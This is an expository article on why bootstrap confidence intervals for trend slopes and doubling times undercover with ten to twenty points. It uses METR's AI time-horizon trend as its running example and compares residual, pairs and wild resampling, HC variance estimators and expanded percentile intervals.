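# Small-sample coverage of bootstrap confidence intervals for trend slopes and doubling times

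## Slopes, doubling times and what a confidence interval promises

A bootstrap confidence interval is a range of values for an unknown quantity, built by repeating one estimate on many artificial data sets drawn from the real one. Researchers often attach such intervals to growth trends, such as the spread of an epidemic or the increase in the power of computer chips. The coverage of these intervals is how often they contain the true value. When a trend has only ten to twenty data points, the coverage of a 95% interval may be noticeably below 95%.

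METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models such as GPT-4, publishes a well-known trend of this size. It measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with 50% probability, where length is the time a human expert needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A revision, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), put the doubling time since 2023 at 130.8 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. It re-estimated 14 models, 11 of which METR counted as state of the art. Reliable new data points are slow to arrive. METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. METR also warns on its running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of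 Frontier AI Models*, that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it has.

### Exponential growth as a straight line

A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at H₀ and doubles b times a year, then after t years it has reached

H = H₀ · 2^(b·t).

Taking logarithms to base 2 on both sides gives

log₂ H = log₂ H₀ + b·t,

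which is a straight line in t with slope b. One step up the vertical axis is one doubling. Horizons of 30, 60 and 120 minutes, for example, have logarithms of 4.91, 5.91 and 6.91. The slope therefore comes in doublings per year, and the doubling time in days is 365.25 divided by the slope. (Anyone who works with natural logarithms has to divide the slope by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, to get doublings.)

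A precise slope estimate does not show that a straight line suits the data. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR compared exponential growth with linear and hyperbolic growth and found that the exponential curve fitted much better. Resampling would not have exposed a wrong choice of curve. In *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, Hesterberg (2014) fitted a straight line to visibly curved data. The lines from the resampled data scattered evenly around the original bad line, so the bootstrap showed no bias.

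A slope can be computed from two points, but it is unreliable. METR estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That is 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days, which is about 20 days longer than the doubling time from METR's own fit to all the models since 2023. The two-point figure depends entirely on two uncertain measurements, and METR's interval for Opus 4.5 alone runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

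The usual remedy is least squares, which picks the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between points and line as small as possible. Write xᵢ for the date of point i, yᵢ for the logarithm of its value, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages. The least-squares slope is

b̂ = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Sxx, where Sxx = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

A point's residual, eᵢ, is the gap between the point and the fitted line. According to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a critique on an internet forum, METR gets its doubling time by first estimating a horizon for each model, then fitting a least-squares line to the horizons against release date. Each model is one point, so the sample size n is the number of models in the fit, however many tasks each attempted.

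### The standard error of a slope

Suppose that a true line exists, with slope β, and that each point departs from it by a random error εᵢ with standard deviation σ. Putting this into the formula for the slope gives

b̂ = β + Σ(xᵢ − x̄)εᵢ / Sxx.

The estimated slope equals the true slope plus a weighted sum of the errors, with the largest weights on the earliest and latest points. If the errors are independent and have equal variance σ², the variance of the estimated slope is σ²/Sxx, as given in lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London. The estimate is therefore more precise when the data have less scatter or the record is longer. Spreading the same number of points over twice the time span halves the standard deviation of the estimated slope.

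Nobody observes σ, because nobody observes the errors. The residuals have to stand in for them, and they are systematically too small, since the fit chose its intercept and slope precisely to shrink them. On average their squares add up to (n − 2)σ² instead of nσ². The textbook estimate, as in the course notes *Inference for Regression*, allows for this:

s² = Σeᵢ² / (n − 2).

With twelve points, dividing by 12 instead of 10 would make the variance estimate a sixth too low on average. The standard error of the slope is s/√Sxx.

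The running example is an invented trend close to METR's. It has n = 12 points, a fitted slope of 2.8 doublings a year and a standard error of 0.28, so its relative standard error (standard error divided by slope) is 10%. The point estimate of the doubling time is 365.25/2.8, or 130 days. If the twelve models appear at even intervals of three months, Sxx is 8.94 and the scatter about the line, s, must be about 0.84 doublings, so a typical model lies above or below the line by a factor of about 1.8.

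### Coverage

In 1937 the statistician Jerzy Neyman defined a confidence interval by two functions of the data, a lower and an upper limit, that enclose the true value with a fixed probability. This probability must hold whatever the true value and the other unknowns are, such as σ in a trend fit. It applies before the data are collected. Once a statistician has computed limits of, say, 1 and 2, the true value either lies between them or does not, so Neyman held that the probability that it does is either zero or one. In the long run, someone who always uses 99% intervals will be right in about 99% of cases, even if every case concerns a different quantity.

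For the running example, we can imagine 10,000 repetitions of the same history, with the same twelve dates and the same true slope but fresh errors each time. Each repetition yields its own slope, s and interval. Coverage is the share of those 10,000 intervals that contain the true slope. Statisticians simulate the repetitions on a computer, where they can set the true slope and count the intervals that contain it. The level stated for the interval, usually 95%, is its nominal level. Carpenter and Bithell (2000), in *Bootstrap confidence intervals*, define the coverage error as the difference between the actual coverage and the nominal level. This error typically shrinks to zero as n grows, but it may still be large at n = 12.

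A 95% interval is meant to miss the true value in 5% of samples. Normally, the true value should lie above the upper end in 2.5% of samples and below the lower end in another 2.5%. These are the one-sided miss rates. A method that misses 4.5% of the time on one side and 0.5% on the other still has 95% coverage overall, but both of its one-sided rates are far from 2.5%. This matters for a growth trend because readers use the two ends for different purposes. The upper end of the interval for the slope marks the fastest growth still compatible with the data. If the true slope exceeds it too often, people who rely on it to prepare for fast growth will too often prepare for too little.

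DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, ask for correct coverage at both ends of an interval and show how a standard interval can fail at each. Their data are immune-cell counts from 20 HIV-positive patients, before and after a year of treatment, with a correlation of 0.723 between the two counts. Under a normal model, the exact 90% interval for the true correlation runs from 0.47 to 0.86. The standard interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, runs from 0.55 to 0.90. If the true correlation were 0.55, a sample value above 0.723 would occur 12% of the time, when it should occur 5% of the time at a correct lower endpoint. If the true correlation were 0.90, a sample value below 0.723 would occur about 1% of the time, also against a correct 5%. Both endpoints are too high, so the interval excludes far too many low values and too few high ones, and these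 errors partly cancel in the total coverage.

Large samples do not always fix this. Hesterberg examined 1,664 telephone repair times, most of them short and a few very long. A 95% interval for their mean fell entirely below the true mean in 3.5% of cases instead of 2.5%.

### The t interval

If σ were known and the errors were normal, the slope plus or minus 1.96 times σ/√Sxx would have exactly 95% coverage. With s in place of σ, the width of the interval becomes random too. At n = 12 the width varies widely, because s falls between 0.57 and 1.43 times σ in 95% of samples. Samples with small residuals produce short intervals, which miss the true slope too often. The longer intervals from other samples miss it less often, but not by enough to bring overall coverage back to 95%.

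The t distribution describes what happens to the ratio

T = (b̂ − β) / (s/√Sxx)

when both its top and its bottom vary. For normal errors, T follows a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, as a textbook from MacEwan University states. This distribution has heavier tails than the normal curve, and it is the same for every β and every σ, which is what Neyman's definition requires. Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution* gives 2.228 as the value that T exceeds 2.5% of the time at 10 degrees of freedom. The t interval for the running example is therefore

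2.8 ± 2.228 × 0.28, or 2.18 to 3.42 doublings a year.

With 1.96, the interval would have been 2.25 to 3.35. At 10 degrees of freedom, T exceeds 1.96 nearly 4% of the time and falls below -1.96 equally often, so this shorter interval has coverage of about 92%.

The t interval is exact if the errors are independent, normally distributed and constant in variance, the three assumptions listed in the University of Amsterdam's *Simple Linear Regression*. Data on AI trends depart from all three to some degree. METR tests models on largely the same tasks, so a quirk in the tasks can push several points in the same direction. The points also differ in precision. METR's interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 74 to 201 minutes, a factor of 2.7, while its interval for Opus 4.5 spans a factor of 4.3.

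Of these assumptions, normality is probably the least worrying. The error in an estimated slope is a weighted sum of the individual errors, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution even when the individual errors are not normal, though twelve points may not bring them much closer. For the mean of exponentially distributed data, which are strongly skewed, Hesterberg calculates that a t interval needs about 5,000 observations before each one-sided miss rate is within 10% of its target. An interval for a slope can need far fewer, because early points have negative weights and late points have positive ones. If the dates lie symmetrically around their average, the skewness from the early points cancels the skewness from the late ones. The cancellation is incomplete when the dates bunch up at one end.

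### The bootstrap and its two errors

The t interval needs a formula for the standard error and a table based on normal errors. The bootstrap replaces both with computation. Its simplest form, which Efron set out in *Bootstrap Methods* (1979), treats the n observed values as the whole population, each with probability 1/n. A computer draws a resample of n values from them at random, with replacement, so some values appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the statistic of interest from the resample, then repeats the process. The results form the bootstrap distribution, which stands in for the unobservable spread of the statistic over repeated real samples.

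Hesterberg illustrates this with the minutes of commercials in ten half-hours of television, which average 9.21. Ten thousand resamples of the ten numbers gave averages with a standard deviation of 0.416 minutes, and the middle 95% of those averages ran from 8.38 to 9.99. That range is the simplest bootstrap interval. The resampled averages cluster around the estimate, 9.21, rather than the unknown true average, so resampling can indicate how far off an estimate may be but cannot improve it.

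Bootstrapping a trend line works in much the same way. Carpenter and Bithell fit a line that predicts 14 babies' weights at 70 to 100 days from their birth weights, and its slope is 0.68. In the resample they print, five babies appear twice, five drop out, and the slope becomes 0.67. Redrawing whole points, as here, is one of several ways to resample a trend.

Carpenter and Bithell distinguish two sources of error in a bootstrap interval. Monte Carlo error comes from drawing a limited number of resamples, and bootstrap error from the fact that the observed data are only a sample of the population.

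More resamples reduce the Monte Carlo error. With 1,000 resamples, the point that should cut off 2.5% of the bootstrap distribution may cut off between 1.5% and 3.5%; with 10,000, the range narrows to between 2.2% and 2.8%. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use, so that two people with the same data get nearly the same answer. He adds that using few resamples does little harm to coverage, because it makes some intervals too long and others too short, and these roughly balance on average.

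Drawing more resamples does not reduce the bootstrap error. Twelve distinct values allow only 1,352,078 different resamples if order does not matter. A computer could go through all of them and eliminate the Monte Carlo error, but the result would still rest on twelve values. Efron demonstrated the problem in his 1979 paper with samples of 13, about the size of many trend fits. He used the bootstrap to estimate the typical error of a sample median, on a scale where the true value was 0.95, and calculated the bootstrap probabilities exactly, without random draws. Ten samples from the same normal population gave estimates between 0.56 and 1.51. In a larger run of 200 samples, the estimates averaged 1.01, close to the true value, but their standard deviation was 0.31, about a third of the quantity he was estimating.

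## What gets resampled in a trend fit

A bootstrap of a trend line can resample whole points, dates included, or keep the dates fixed and resample only the residuals. The choice can change the width of the interval considerably. Carpenter and Bithell advise making the simulation match, as closely as possible, the process that produced the data. For a trend, this means deciding whether the dates could have been different and whether the errors have the same distribution at every date.

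### Residual, pairs and wild resampling

Residual resampling keeps the dates fixed:

1. Fit the line and compute the residuals e₁, …, eₙ.
2. At each date xᵢ, draw one of the n residuals at random, with replacement, and add it to the height of the fitted line.
3. Fit a new line to these artificial values and record its slope.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.

Suppose the fitted line is at 64 minutes, or 6 on the log₂ scale, on the release date of some AI model. If the computer draws a residual of 0.5, the model's artificial time horizon is 2^6.5, or about 91 minutes. That residual may come from a model released five years earlier, so the method makes sense only if the errors at all dates follow the same distribution. El Karoui and Purdom (2016) point out in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* that the method also assumes the straight line is correct.

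Pairs resampling, which Carpenter and Bithell used for the babies' weights, draws n whole points with replacement and fits a line to them. Each value stays with its own date, so if early measurements are noisy, they are noisy in the resamples too. The method doesn't require a straight trend or equal variances, but it assumes that the points are independent draws from a population of dates and values, so collecting the data again would give different dates.

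Wild resampling keeps the dates fixed and also leaves each residual at its own date. Only the sign is random:

yᵢ* = â + b̂xᵢ + vᵢeᵢ, where vᵢ is +1 or −1 with probability ½ each.

Here â is the fitted intercept. The errors must be independent, but their variances may differ from date to date. In the artificial data, each date has only two possible values, so twelve points allow 2¹² = 4,096 different resamples.

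Freedman (1981) developed the theory of the first two methods in *Bootstrapping Regression Models*. He resampled residuals, after subtracting their mean, when the x values are fixed and the errors share a common variance. (In a fit with an intercept, the mean is already zero.) His example was precision weighing at the US National Bureau of Standards, where the uncertainty comes from the measurements. When the points are a random sample from a population, the size of the errors may depend on x. Resampling residuals would destroy that dependence, so he resampled whole points instead. Freedman proved that each method gives the right distribution of the estimates in its own situation as n grows, but this guarantees little at n = 12.

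That left out data with fixed dates and unequal variances. Wu (1986), in *Jackknife, Bootstrap and Other Resampling Methods in Regression Analysis*, found faults in the variance estimates of three bootstrap methods for regression and proposed a more general way to resample residuals that allows for unequal variances. Regina Liu developed the idea into the wild bootstrap in 1988. Mammen (1993), in *Bootstrap and Wild Bootstrap for High Dimensional Linear Models*, studied when it works in models with many coefficients. He also suggested replacing the coin flip with an asymmetric draw, in which vᵢ is −0.618 with probability 0.72 and 1.618 with probability 0.28. Both draws have mean 0 and variance 1, but the asymmetric one also preserves the skewness of the residuals.

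The coin flip seems to be the better choice in small samples. In *The Wild Bootstrap, Tamed at Last*, Davidson and Flachaire (2007) simulated samples of ten with one extreme point and very unequal variances. Tests based on the coin flip were never less accurate than tests based on Mammen's draw, and were generally more accurate, even when the errors were skewed. An improved version of pairs resampling did substantially worse than either. These results are for hypothesis tests, and Davidson and Flachaire warn that ordinary confidence intervals do not get the same benefit. They recommend building an interval by testing many candidate slopes and keeping those that the test does not reject.

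### Should the dates stay fixed?

Hesterberg argues for keeping the dates, the x values of the fit, fixed even when they arose partly by chance. The textbook standard error of the slope, s/√Sxx, already does this, and statisticians use it whether or not the x values were random. His reason is that Sxx, which measures how spread out the dates are, is known. If the dates happen to be widely spread, the data determine the slope more precisely, and the interval should reflect this. Pairs resampling also draws samples whose dates are more or less spread out than the observed ones.

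He also gives a practical reason. If a regression includes a category with only five observations, some resamples will omit all five, and the software will fail to estimate the category's effect. Others will include one or two, and the software will return a very unreliable estimate without warning. The few earliest points in a trend fit can cause the same trouble.

The case for treating dates as random is strongest when the trend is not quite straight. *Calibrated Percentile Double Bootstrap For Robust Linear Regression Inference* (McCarthy, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) defines the target as the slope of the best straight-line approximation to a possibly curved relationship. If growth has sped up, a sample with many recent models gives a steeper line than a sample with many old ones, even without measurement error. Pairs resampling includes this variation, but standard errors from the usual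 linear theory omit it, however large the sample.

This argument is less convincing for AI trends because AI models are not random draws from a population of dates and capabilities. Developers release them in sequence, often building on earlier ones, and analysts may keep only those that were state of the art at release. It is therefore unclear what a fresh sample of dates would mean, and treating the dates as fixed is easier to defend. If the trend visibly bends, it is better to fit a different curve than to change the bootstrap method.

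### One early, isolated point

Many technology trends have a few early points and a crowd of recent ones. Take a fit to twelve models with these dates, in years since the first:

0, 1.3, 3.1, 4.1, 4.7, 5.0, 5.2, 5.3, 5.6, 5.8, 6.0, 6.2.

The average date is 4.36 and Sxx is 41.8. The leverage of point i is

hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)²/Sxx.

The leverage is 0.54 for the first point, 0.31 for the second and less than 0.17 for each of the others. If the first value were one doubling higher, the fitted line at that date would rise by 0.54 doublings. The leverages in a straight-line fit add up to 2, so the first point has more than a quarter of the total. With twelve evenly spaced dates, its leverage would be 0.29.

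Each of the twelve draws in a pairs resample misses the first point with probability 11/12, so (11/12)¹² = 35% of resamples omit it. Without it, Sxx falls from 41.8 to 21.1 and the standard error of the slope rises by a factor of √(41.8/21.1) = 1.41, compared with 1.14 if the dates were evenly spaced. In 11% of resamples the first two points are both missing. The remaining dates then span barely three years, Sxx is 8.0, and the standard error is 2.3 times the original. In 3% of resamples the first three points are all missing, and the factor is 3.4. A 95% interval depends on the outer 2.5% at each end of the bootstrap distribution, so even the rarest of these cases can affect its endpoints.

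Omitting the first point also moves the slope. If b̂₍₁₎ is the slope without it, then

b̂ − b̂₍₁₎ = (x₁ − x̄)e₁ / [Sxx(1 − h₁)].

If the first point has a residual of typical size, slopes from the 35% of resamples that omit it center about one standard error from the original slope and are spread widely. Another 38% of resamples include the point once, and their slopes center near the original. The point appears twice in 19%, which shifts the center about 0.3 standard errors in the opposite direction, and more than twice in the remaining 7%.

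The bootstrap distribution is a mixture of these clusters. When the first residual is typical, the clusters overlap and form one lopsided hump with a long tail. When the first point lies far from the line fitted to the other points, the clusters separate and the distribution becomes visibly lumpy. Its shape then mainly reflects how often that point happened to be drawn, and drawing more resamples makes the lumps sharper.

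The same mechanism makes pairs-resampling intervals too wide in regressions with many predictors. El Karoui and Purdom proved that, for least squares, pairs resampling overstates the variance of an estimated coefficient when the number of coefficients is a sizable fraction of n. Liang and Ma (2026), in *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models*, explain that a few resamples in which the predictors barely vary can dominate the bootstrap variance. In a trend fit, the equivalent is a resample that contains only recent models.

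### Errors that change in size over time

The textbook standard error assumes one error variance for all dates. If point i has its own variance σᵢ², the variance of the slope is

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²σᵢ² / Sxx².

Each point's error variance is weighted in proportion to the squared distance between its date and the average date. In the twelve-date example, the first point has 45% of the total weight and the second has 22%.

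Suppose the error in the first measurement has twice the standard deviation of the others. The true standard error of the slope is then 54% higher than with equal standard deviations. The textbook formula gives a value only about 7% higher, because it averages the squared residuals over all dates, so its estimate is 31% too low. Residual resampling has the same fault, since it spreads the large early errors across the whole period. If the last six models are the noisy ones instead, the textbook standard error is 19% too high, because their noise inflates the overall scatter while the slope depends mostly on the early models. Unequal variances can therefore make an interval too narrow or too wide. This is a realistic concern for METR's trend, whose points differ in precision.

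Hesterberg suggests drawing each residual from nearby dates when the variance changes. This could work among the recent models in the example, but the first point's nearest neighbors are 1.3 and 3.1 years away.

Wild and pairs resampling avoid the problem by leaving each residual at its own date. *Efficiency and Robustness in Resampling* (Liu and Singh, 1992) divides resampling methods for regression into efficient and robust types. Residual resampling is efficient because it pools all residuals to estimate one variance, which is the best use of the data if the variance is the same at every date. Wild and pairs resampling are robust: they are somewhat less precise but remain valid, in large samples, when the variances differ.

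Robust methods have a counterpart that needs no simulation, called HC0, which replaces the unknown σᵢ² in the formula above with the squared residual eᵢ². HC0 was the first "heteroskedasticity-consistent" variance estimator, and economists know it from a 1980 paper by Halbert White. MacKinnon (2011), in *Thirty Years of Heteroskedasticity-Robust Inference*, recalls that it was surprising because a single squared residual is a very unreliable estimate of the variance at its date, and econometricians had believed that they needed a good estimate for every date. White showed that the weighted sum can be accurate even though its individual terms are not. But this relies on averaging over many terms, and in the twelve-date example two points have two thirds of the weight.

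### Residuals that are too small

HC0 has another weakness, which is also worst at isolated points. A point with high leverage pulls the fitted line towards itself, so its residual is smaller than its true error. With equal error variances,

variance of eᵢ = σ²(1 − hᵢ).

In the example, the first residual has a standard deviation of 0.68σ, while those of the last ten points all exceed 0.91σ. HC0 thus puts the most weight on the residual that has shrunk the most. On average, its estimate of the slope's variance is 64% of the true value, so the standard error is about 20% too small. Plain residual resampling has a smaller shortfall. It multiplies the standard error by √((n−2)/n), which makes it 9% too small at n = 12.

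The remedy is to enlarge each residual to undo the shrinkage:

eᵢ / √(1 − hᵢ).

The adjustment increases the first residual by a factor of 1.47 and the others by much less. If the errors have equal variance, all the adjusted residuals have variance σ². Carpenter and Bithell begin their residual-resampling algorithm by adjusting the residuals to have equal means and variances. In wild resampling, the adjusted residual replaces eᵢ in the formula for yᵢ*.

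Variance estimators that correct the residuals are named HC1 to HC4. The table shows how each one modifies the squared residual and what it gives on average for the twelve dates when the error variances are equal.

| Estimator | Replacement for σᵢ² | Average estimate divided by true variance of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| HC0 | eᵢ² | 0.64 |
| HC1 | eᵢ² · n/(n − 2) | 0.77 |
| HC2 | eᵢ²/(1 − hᵢ) | 1.00 |
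| HC3 | eᵢ²/(1 − hᵢ)² | 1.68 |
| HC4 | eᵢ²/(1 − hᵢ)^δᵢ, with δᵢ = min(4, nhᵢ/2) | 3.14 |

HC1 enlarges all residuals equally, which is not enough for a point with a leverage of 0.54. HC2 uses the adjusted residual and is exactly right on average here. HC3 comes from the jackknife, which refits the line n times, leaving out a different point each time. It uses eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), the gap between point i and the line fitted to all the other points. That gap includes both the error in the point and the error in that line, so it is too large on average.

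The ranking is less clear when the variances differ. If the first measurement is again twice as noisy as the rest, the HC2 standard error is about 13% too small and the HC3 standard error about 18% too large. MacKinnon tested these estimators on deliberately difficult samples of 40 and found that tests with HC1 rejected true hypotheses too often and tests with HC4 too rarely. Tests with the other estimators could err in either direction, depending on how unequal the variances were.

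With many resamples, the variance of the wild bootstrap slopes converges to HC2 or HC3, depending on the residual adjustment. As MacKinnon notes, resampling only the slope therefore takes a lot of computation to reproduce a simple formula, and the wild bootstrap is more useful for resampling a t statistic. Pairs resampling gives a variance close to HC0. It has two opposing errors, because its residuals are too small, which narrows the distribution of slopes, and its dates vary between resamples, which widens it.

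The two errors need not cancel. The widening is the larger error in the settings that El Karoui and Purdom studied, but *Bootstrap Inference with a Randomly Assigned Regressor* (2026) shows that in its setting pairs intervals can be too narrow, correct or too wide, depending on the sign of a covariance term. Release dates are not randomly assigned, so this result does not carry over directly to trends. It is still a reason not to assume that pairs resampling is the cautious choice.

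An estimator that is right on average can still be far off in a particular sample. In the example, the first point's squared residual typically contributes 45% of HC2. If that point falls exactly on the fitted line, its residual is zero, and wild resampling leaves it on the line every time. The estimated standard error is then about a quarter too small. If the residual is twice its typical size, the estimate is about 50% too large. Without assuming equal variances, one cannot tell from the other eleven points which of these has happened.

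A t quantile with fewer degrees of freedom can allow for this instability. Robert Bell and Daniel McCaffrey proposed a formula in 2002 that chooses the degrees of freedom to match the variability of HC2. For the twelve dates, with equal variances, it gives about 2.6 instead of the usual 10, which raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 2.228 to about 3.5. The interval becomes much wider in exchange for protection against unequal variances. *From Replications to Revelations* (2024) compared methods in simulations based on regressions from 155 reproduction packages of leading economics journals, and HC2 with these degrees of freedom did best among the established ones. In 15.6% of cases, at least one observation had a leverage of exactly one. The fitted line or surface then passes through that point whatever its value, so the residual is always zero and the HC2 correction divides zero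 by zero.

### Errors that persist from one point to the next

All the methods so far assume independent errors. If neighboring points tend to deviate from the trend in the same direction, twelve points contain less information than twelve independent ones, and the intervals are usually too narrow. Resampling then has to reproduce the dependence, as *Limit Theory under Network Dependence and Nonstationarity* (2023) notes for time series in general. If the errors come from shared test tasks, the bootstrap should resample the tasks, as METR does.

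The standard way to handle dependence over time is block resampling, which cuts the residuals into runs of consecutive points and redraws whole runs. With n = 15, runs of five points preserve some of the dependence, but there are only three of them, so only 27 arrangements are possible. Runs of three allow 3,125 arrangements but break the sequence after every third point. Overlapping runs would add arrangements but no new data. A sample this small also makes it hard to tell whether blocks are necessary. The estimated correlation between neighboring residuals has a standard error of about 0.26, so a true correlation of 0.4 could easily go undetected.

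## The percentile interval and why it is too narrow with ten to twenty points

The percentile interval is the middle 95% of the bootstrap distribution. For a trend, the computer sorts the resampled slopes and discards the lowest and highest 2.5%. With 10,000 resamples, the interval runs from about the 250th slope to the 9,750th. Hesterberg recommends the percentile interval for introductory courses because students find it intuitive, but he warns that it is too narrow in small samples.

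In his ten television recordings, for example, the percentile interval for the average minutes of commercials was 8.38 to 9.99. The textbook standard error is 0.441 and the t quantile for nine degrees of freedom is 2.262, so the t interval runs from 8.21 to 10.21. The percentile interval is about a fifth shorter.

### Two causes of the narrowness

For a mean, the bootstrap uses the average squared deviation from the sample mean, which is too small for the same reason that the squared residuals of a fitted line are. The usual formula for s² corrects for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, so the bootstrap standard error is √((n−1)/n) times the textbook one. Hesterberg calls this shortfall narrowness bias.

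The percentile interval is also too narrow because it extends too few standard errors on each side. If the bootstrap distribution is roughly normal, its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles lie about 1.96 of its standard deviations from the center. The t interval uses a larger multiplier to allow for samples that happen to understate the scatter. The percentile interval makes no such allowance, because resampling one sample does not show how much the interval's width would vary between samples.

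Hesterberg tabulates both effects for the mean of normal data. The last column below doubles his one-sided miss rate and subtracts it from 100%.

| n | Bootstrap standard error divided by textbook standard error | Normal quantile divided by t quantile | One-sided miss rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.706 | 7.7% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.866 | 4.8% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.936 | 3.6% | 93% |
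| 40 | 0.987 | 0.969 | 3.0% | 94% |
| 80 | 0.994 | 0.985 | 2.8% | 94% |

Even with a large total sample, the bootstrap can underestimate the standard error if the analysis splits the sample into small groups. Hesterberg taught a course for the UK Department of Work and Pensions, which wanted to bootstrap a survey of welfare cheating. The survey had only two people in each stratum, so the bootstrap standard error would have been √(1/2) times the correct value, or about 29% too small, however many strata there were.

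### From a mean to a slope

A trend line has two coefficients, an intercept and a slope, so the shortfall is larger. In residual resampling, the slope of a resample is

b̂* = b̂ + Σ(xᵢ − x̄)eᵢ* / Sxx,

where eᵢ* is the residual that the computer drew for date i. The draws are independent, and each has variance Σeᵢ²/n, or s²(n − 2)/n. The standard deviation of the bootstrap distribution is then

√((n−2)/n) · s/√Sxx.

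If this distribution is roughly normal, the percentile interval is

b̂ ± 1.96 · √((n−2)/n) · s/√Sxx.

It contains the true slope whenever T, the ratio behind the t interval, lies between −1.96√((n−2)/n) and 1.96√((n−2)/n). With normal errors, therefore,

coverage = P( |t with n − 2 degrees of freedom| < 1.96√((n−2)/n) ).

For n = 12, √(10/12) = 0.913, and 1.96 × 0.913 = 1.789. A t variable with 10 degrees of freedom falls outside ±1.789 with probability 10.4%, so coverage is 89.6%.

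The next table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes. Each multiplier is the number of textbook standard errors that the interval extends on either side of the estimate.

| n | Multiplier, percentile interval | Multiplier, t interval | One-sided miss rate, percentile interval | Coverage, percentile interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.66 | 2.57 | 7.9% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 1.75 | 2.31 | 5.9% | 88.2% |
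| 12 | 1.79 | 2.23 | 5.2% | 89.6% |
| 15 | 1.82 | 2.16 | 4.6% | 90.9% |
| 20 | 1.86 | 2.10 | 4.0% | 92.1% |

At n = 12, the wrong divisor alone would reduce coverage from 95% to 93.1%, and the normal quantile alone would reduce it to 92.2%. With both errors, the true slope lies outside the interval about twice as often as it should.

In the running example, the percentile interval is 2.8 ± 1.789 × 0.28, or 2.30 to 3.30 doublings a year, compared with 2.18 to 3.42 for the t interval. An upper limit on growth calculated this way falls below the true slope in 5.2% of repetitions instead of the nominal 2.5%.

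The formula assumes that the bootstrap distribution is close to normal, which is reasonable if the dates are symmetric around their average. The distribution is then exactly symmetric, even when the residuals are skewed. This is because reversing the order of the residuals in any resample gives an equally likely resample whose slope deviates from b̂ by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the dates bunch up at one end, the distribution can be somewhat skewed, by an amount that differs from sample to sample. This variation moves the interval's endpoints and tends to reduce coverage further.

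The formula also applies only to residual resampling. Pairs resampling has the additional errors described in the previous section, which can make its interval wider or narrower than the formula gives.

Coverage is lower for fits with more coefficients. Hesterberg gives the general factor for residual resampling as √((n−p)/n), where p is the number of coefficients. An analyst who thinks that growth sped up at a known date might fit separate lines before and after it, which requires four coefficients. With twelve points and one pooled error variance, the same calculation gives 85% coverage for either slope.

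### The expanded percentile interval

Hesterberg's remedy is to take percentiles further out in the same bootstrap distribution. He derives the adjustment for a mean, and it carries over to a slope. The aim is to find a tail level α whose normal quantile, z, gives the percentile interval the same half-width as the t interval:

z · √((n−2)/n) = t,

where t is the 97.5% quantile with n − 2 degrees of freedom. Solving for z gives z = √(n/(n−2)) · t, and the tail level is

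α = Φ( −√(n/(n−2)) · t ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. For n = 12, √1.2 × 2.228 = 2.441 and Φ(−2.441) = 0.73%. The interval then runs from the 0.73rd to the 99.27th percentile, which in the running example is 2.18 to 3.42, the same as the t interval. At n = 10 the percentiles are the 0.5th and 99.5th, and at n = 20 the 1.3rd and 98.7th.

For a mean, the factor is √(n/(n−1)), and Hesterberg's tail levels rise from 0.10% at n = 5 to 2.26% at n = 80. He prefers shifting the percentiles to stretching the interval by a fixed ratio because the result doesn't depend on the scale used for the calculation, which will matter for doubling times.

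Estimating the outer percentiles takes more resamples. With 1,000 resamples and n = 12, the lower end of the interval is roughly the seventh-smallest slope, which can vary noticeably between runs. With 10,000, it is roughly the 73rd-smallest, which is more stable. More resamples don't help if the resampling scheme can produce too few distinct results. Wild resampling of seven points allows only 2⁷ = 128 sign patterns, each with probability 0.78%, but the formula for n = 7 requires the outer 0.12%.

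The expanded interval also depends on the t interval's assumptions, because its tail level is calculated for normal errors with equal variance. Adjusting the tail level cannot correct for skewness or for a poorly measured early point.

### Making the bootstrap distribution wider

Some repairs change the resampling instead of the percentiles. The simplest rescales the residuals before drawing from them. Multiplying each one by √(n/(n−2)), or 1.095 at n = 12, makes the bootstrap standard error match the textbook one. The leverage adjustment from the previous section, eᵢ/√(1 − hᵢ), makes the same correction on average, but enlarges the residuals of isolated points more because the fit shrinks those more.

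Rescaling the residuals does not correct the second cause. After rescaling, the ordinary percentile interval extends 1.96 textbook standard errors on each side, and its coverage is 91.4% at n = 10, 92.2% at n = 12 and 93.4% at n = 20. An analyst who rescales the residuals and also uses the expanded interval should leave out the factor √(n/(n−2)), because rescaling already makes that correction. Without the factor, the tail level at n = 12 is Φ(−2.228), or 1.3%.

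Another option is smoothing, which adds a small normal disturbance to each drawn value. Hesterberg shows that a disturbance with standard deviation s/√n exactly offsets the narrowness bias of the interval for a mean. A slope needs a larger disturbance because the variance of a drawn residual falls short of s² by 2s²/n. The standard deviation must then be s√(2/n), which is 0.34 doublings in the running example.

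Hesterberg also proposes the bootknife, which combines the bootstrap with the jackknife. For each resample, it leaves out one observation, then draws n values with replacement from the other n − 1. An alternative is to draw resamples of size n − 1 from the full data. Both methods add the right amount of variability for a mean.

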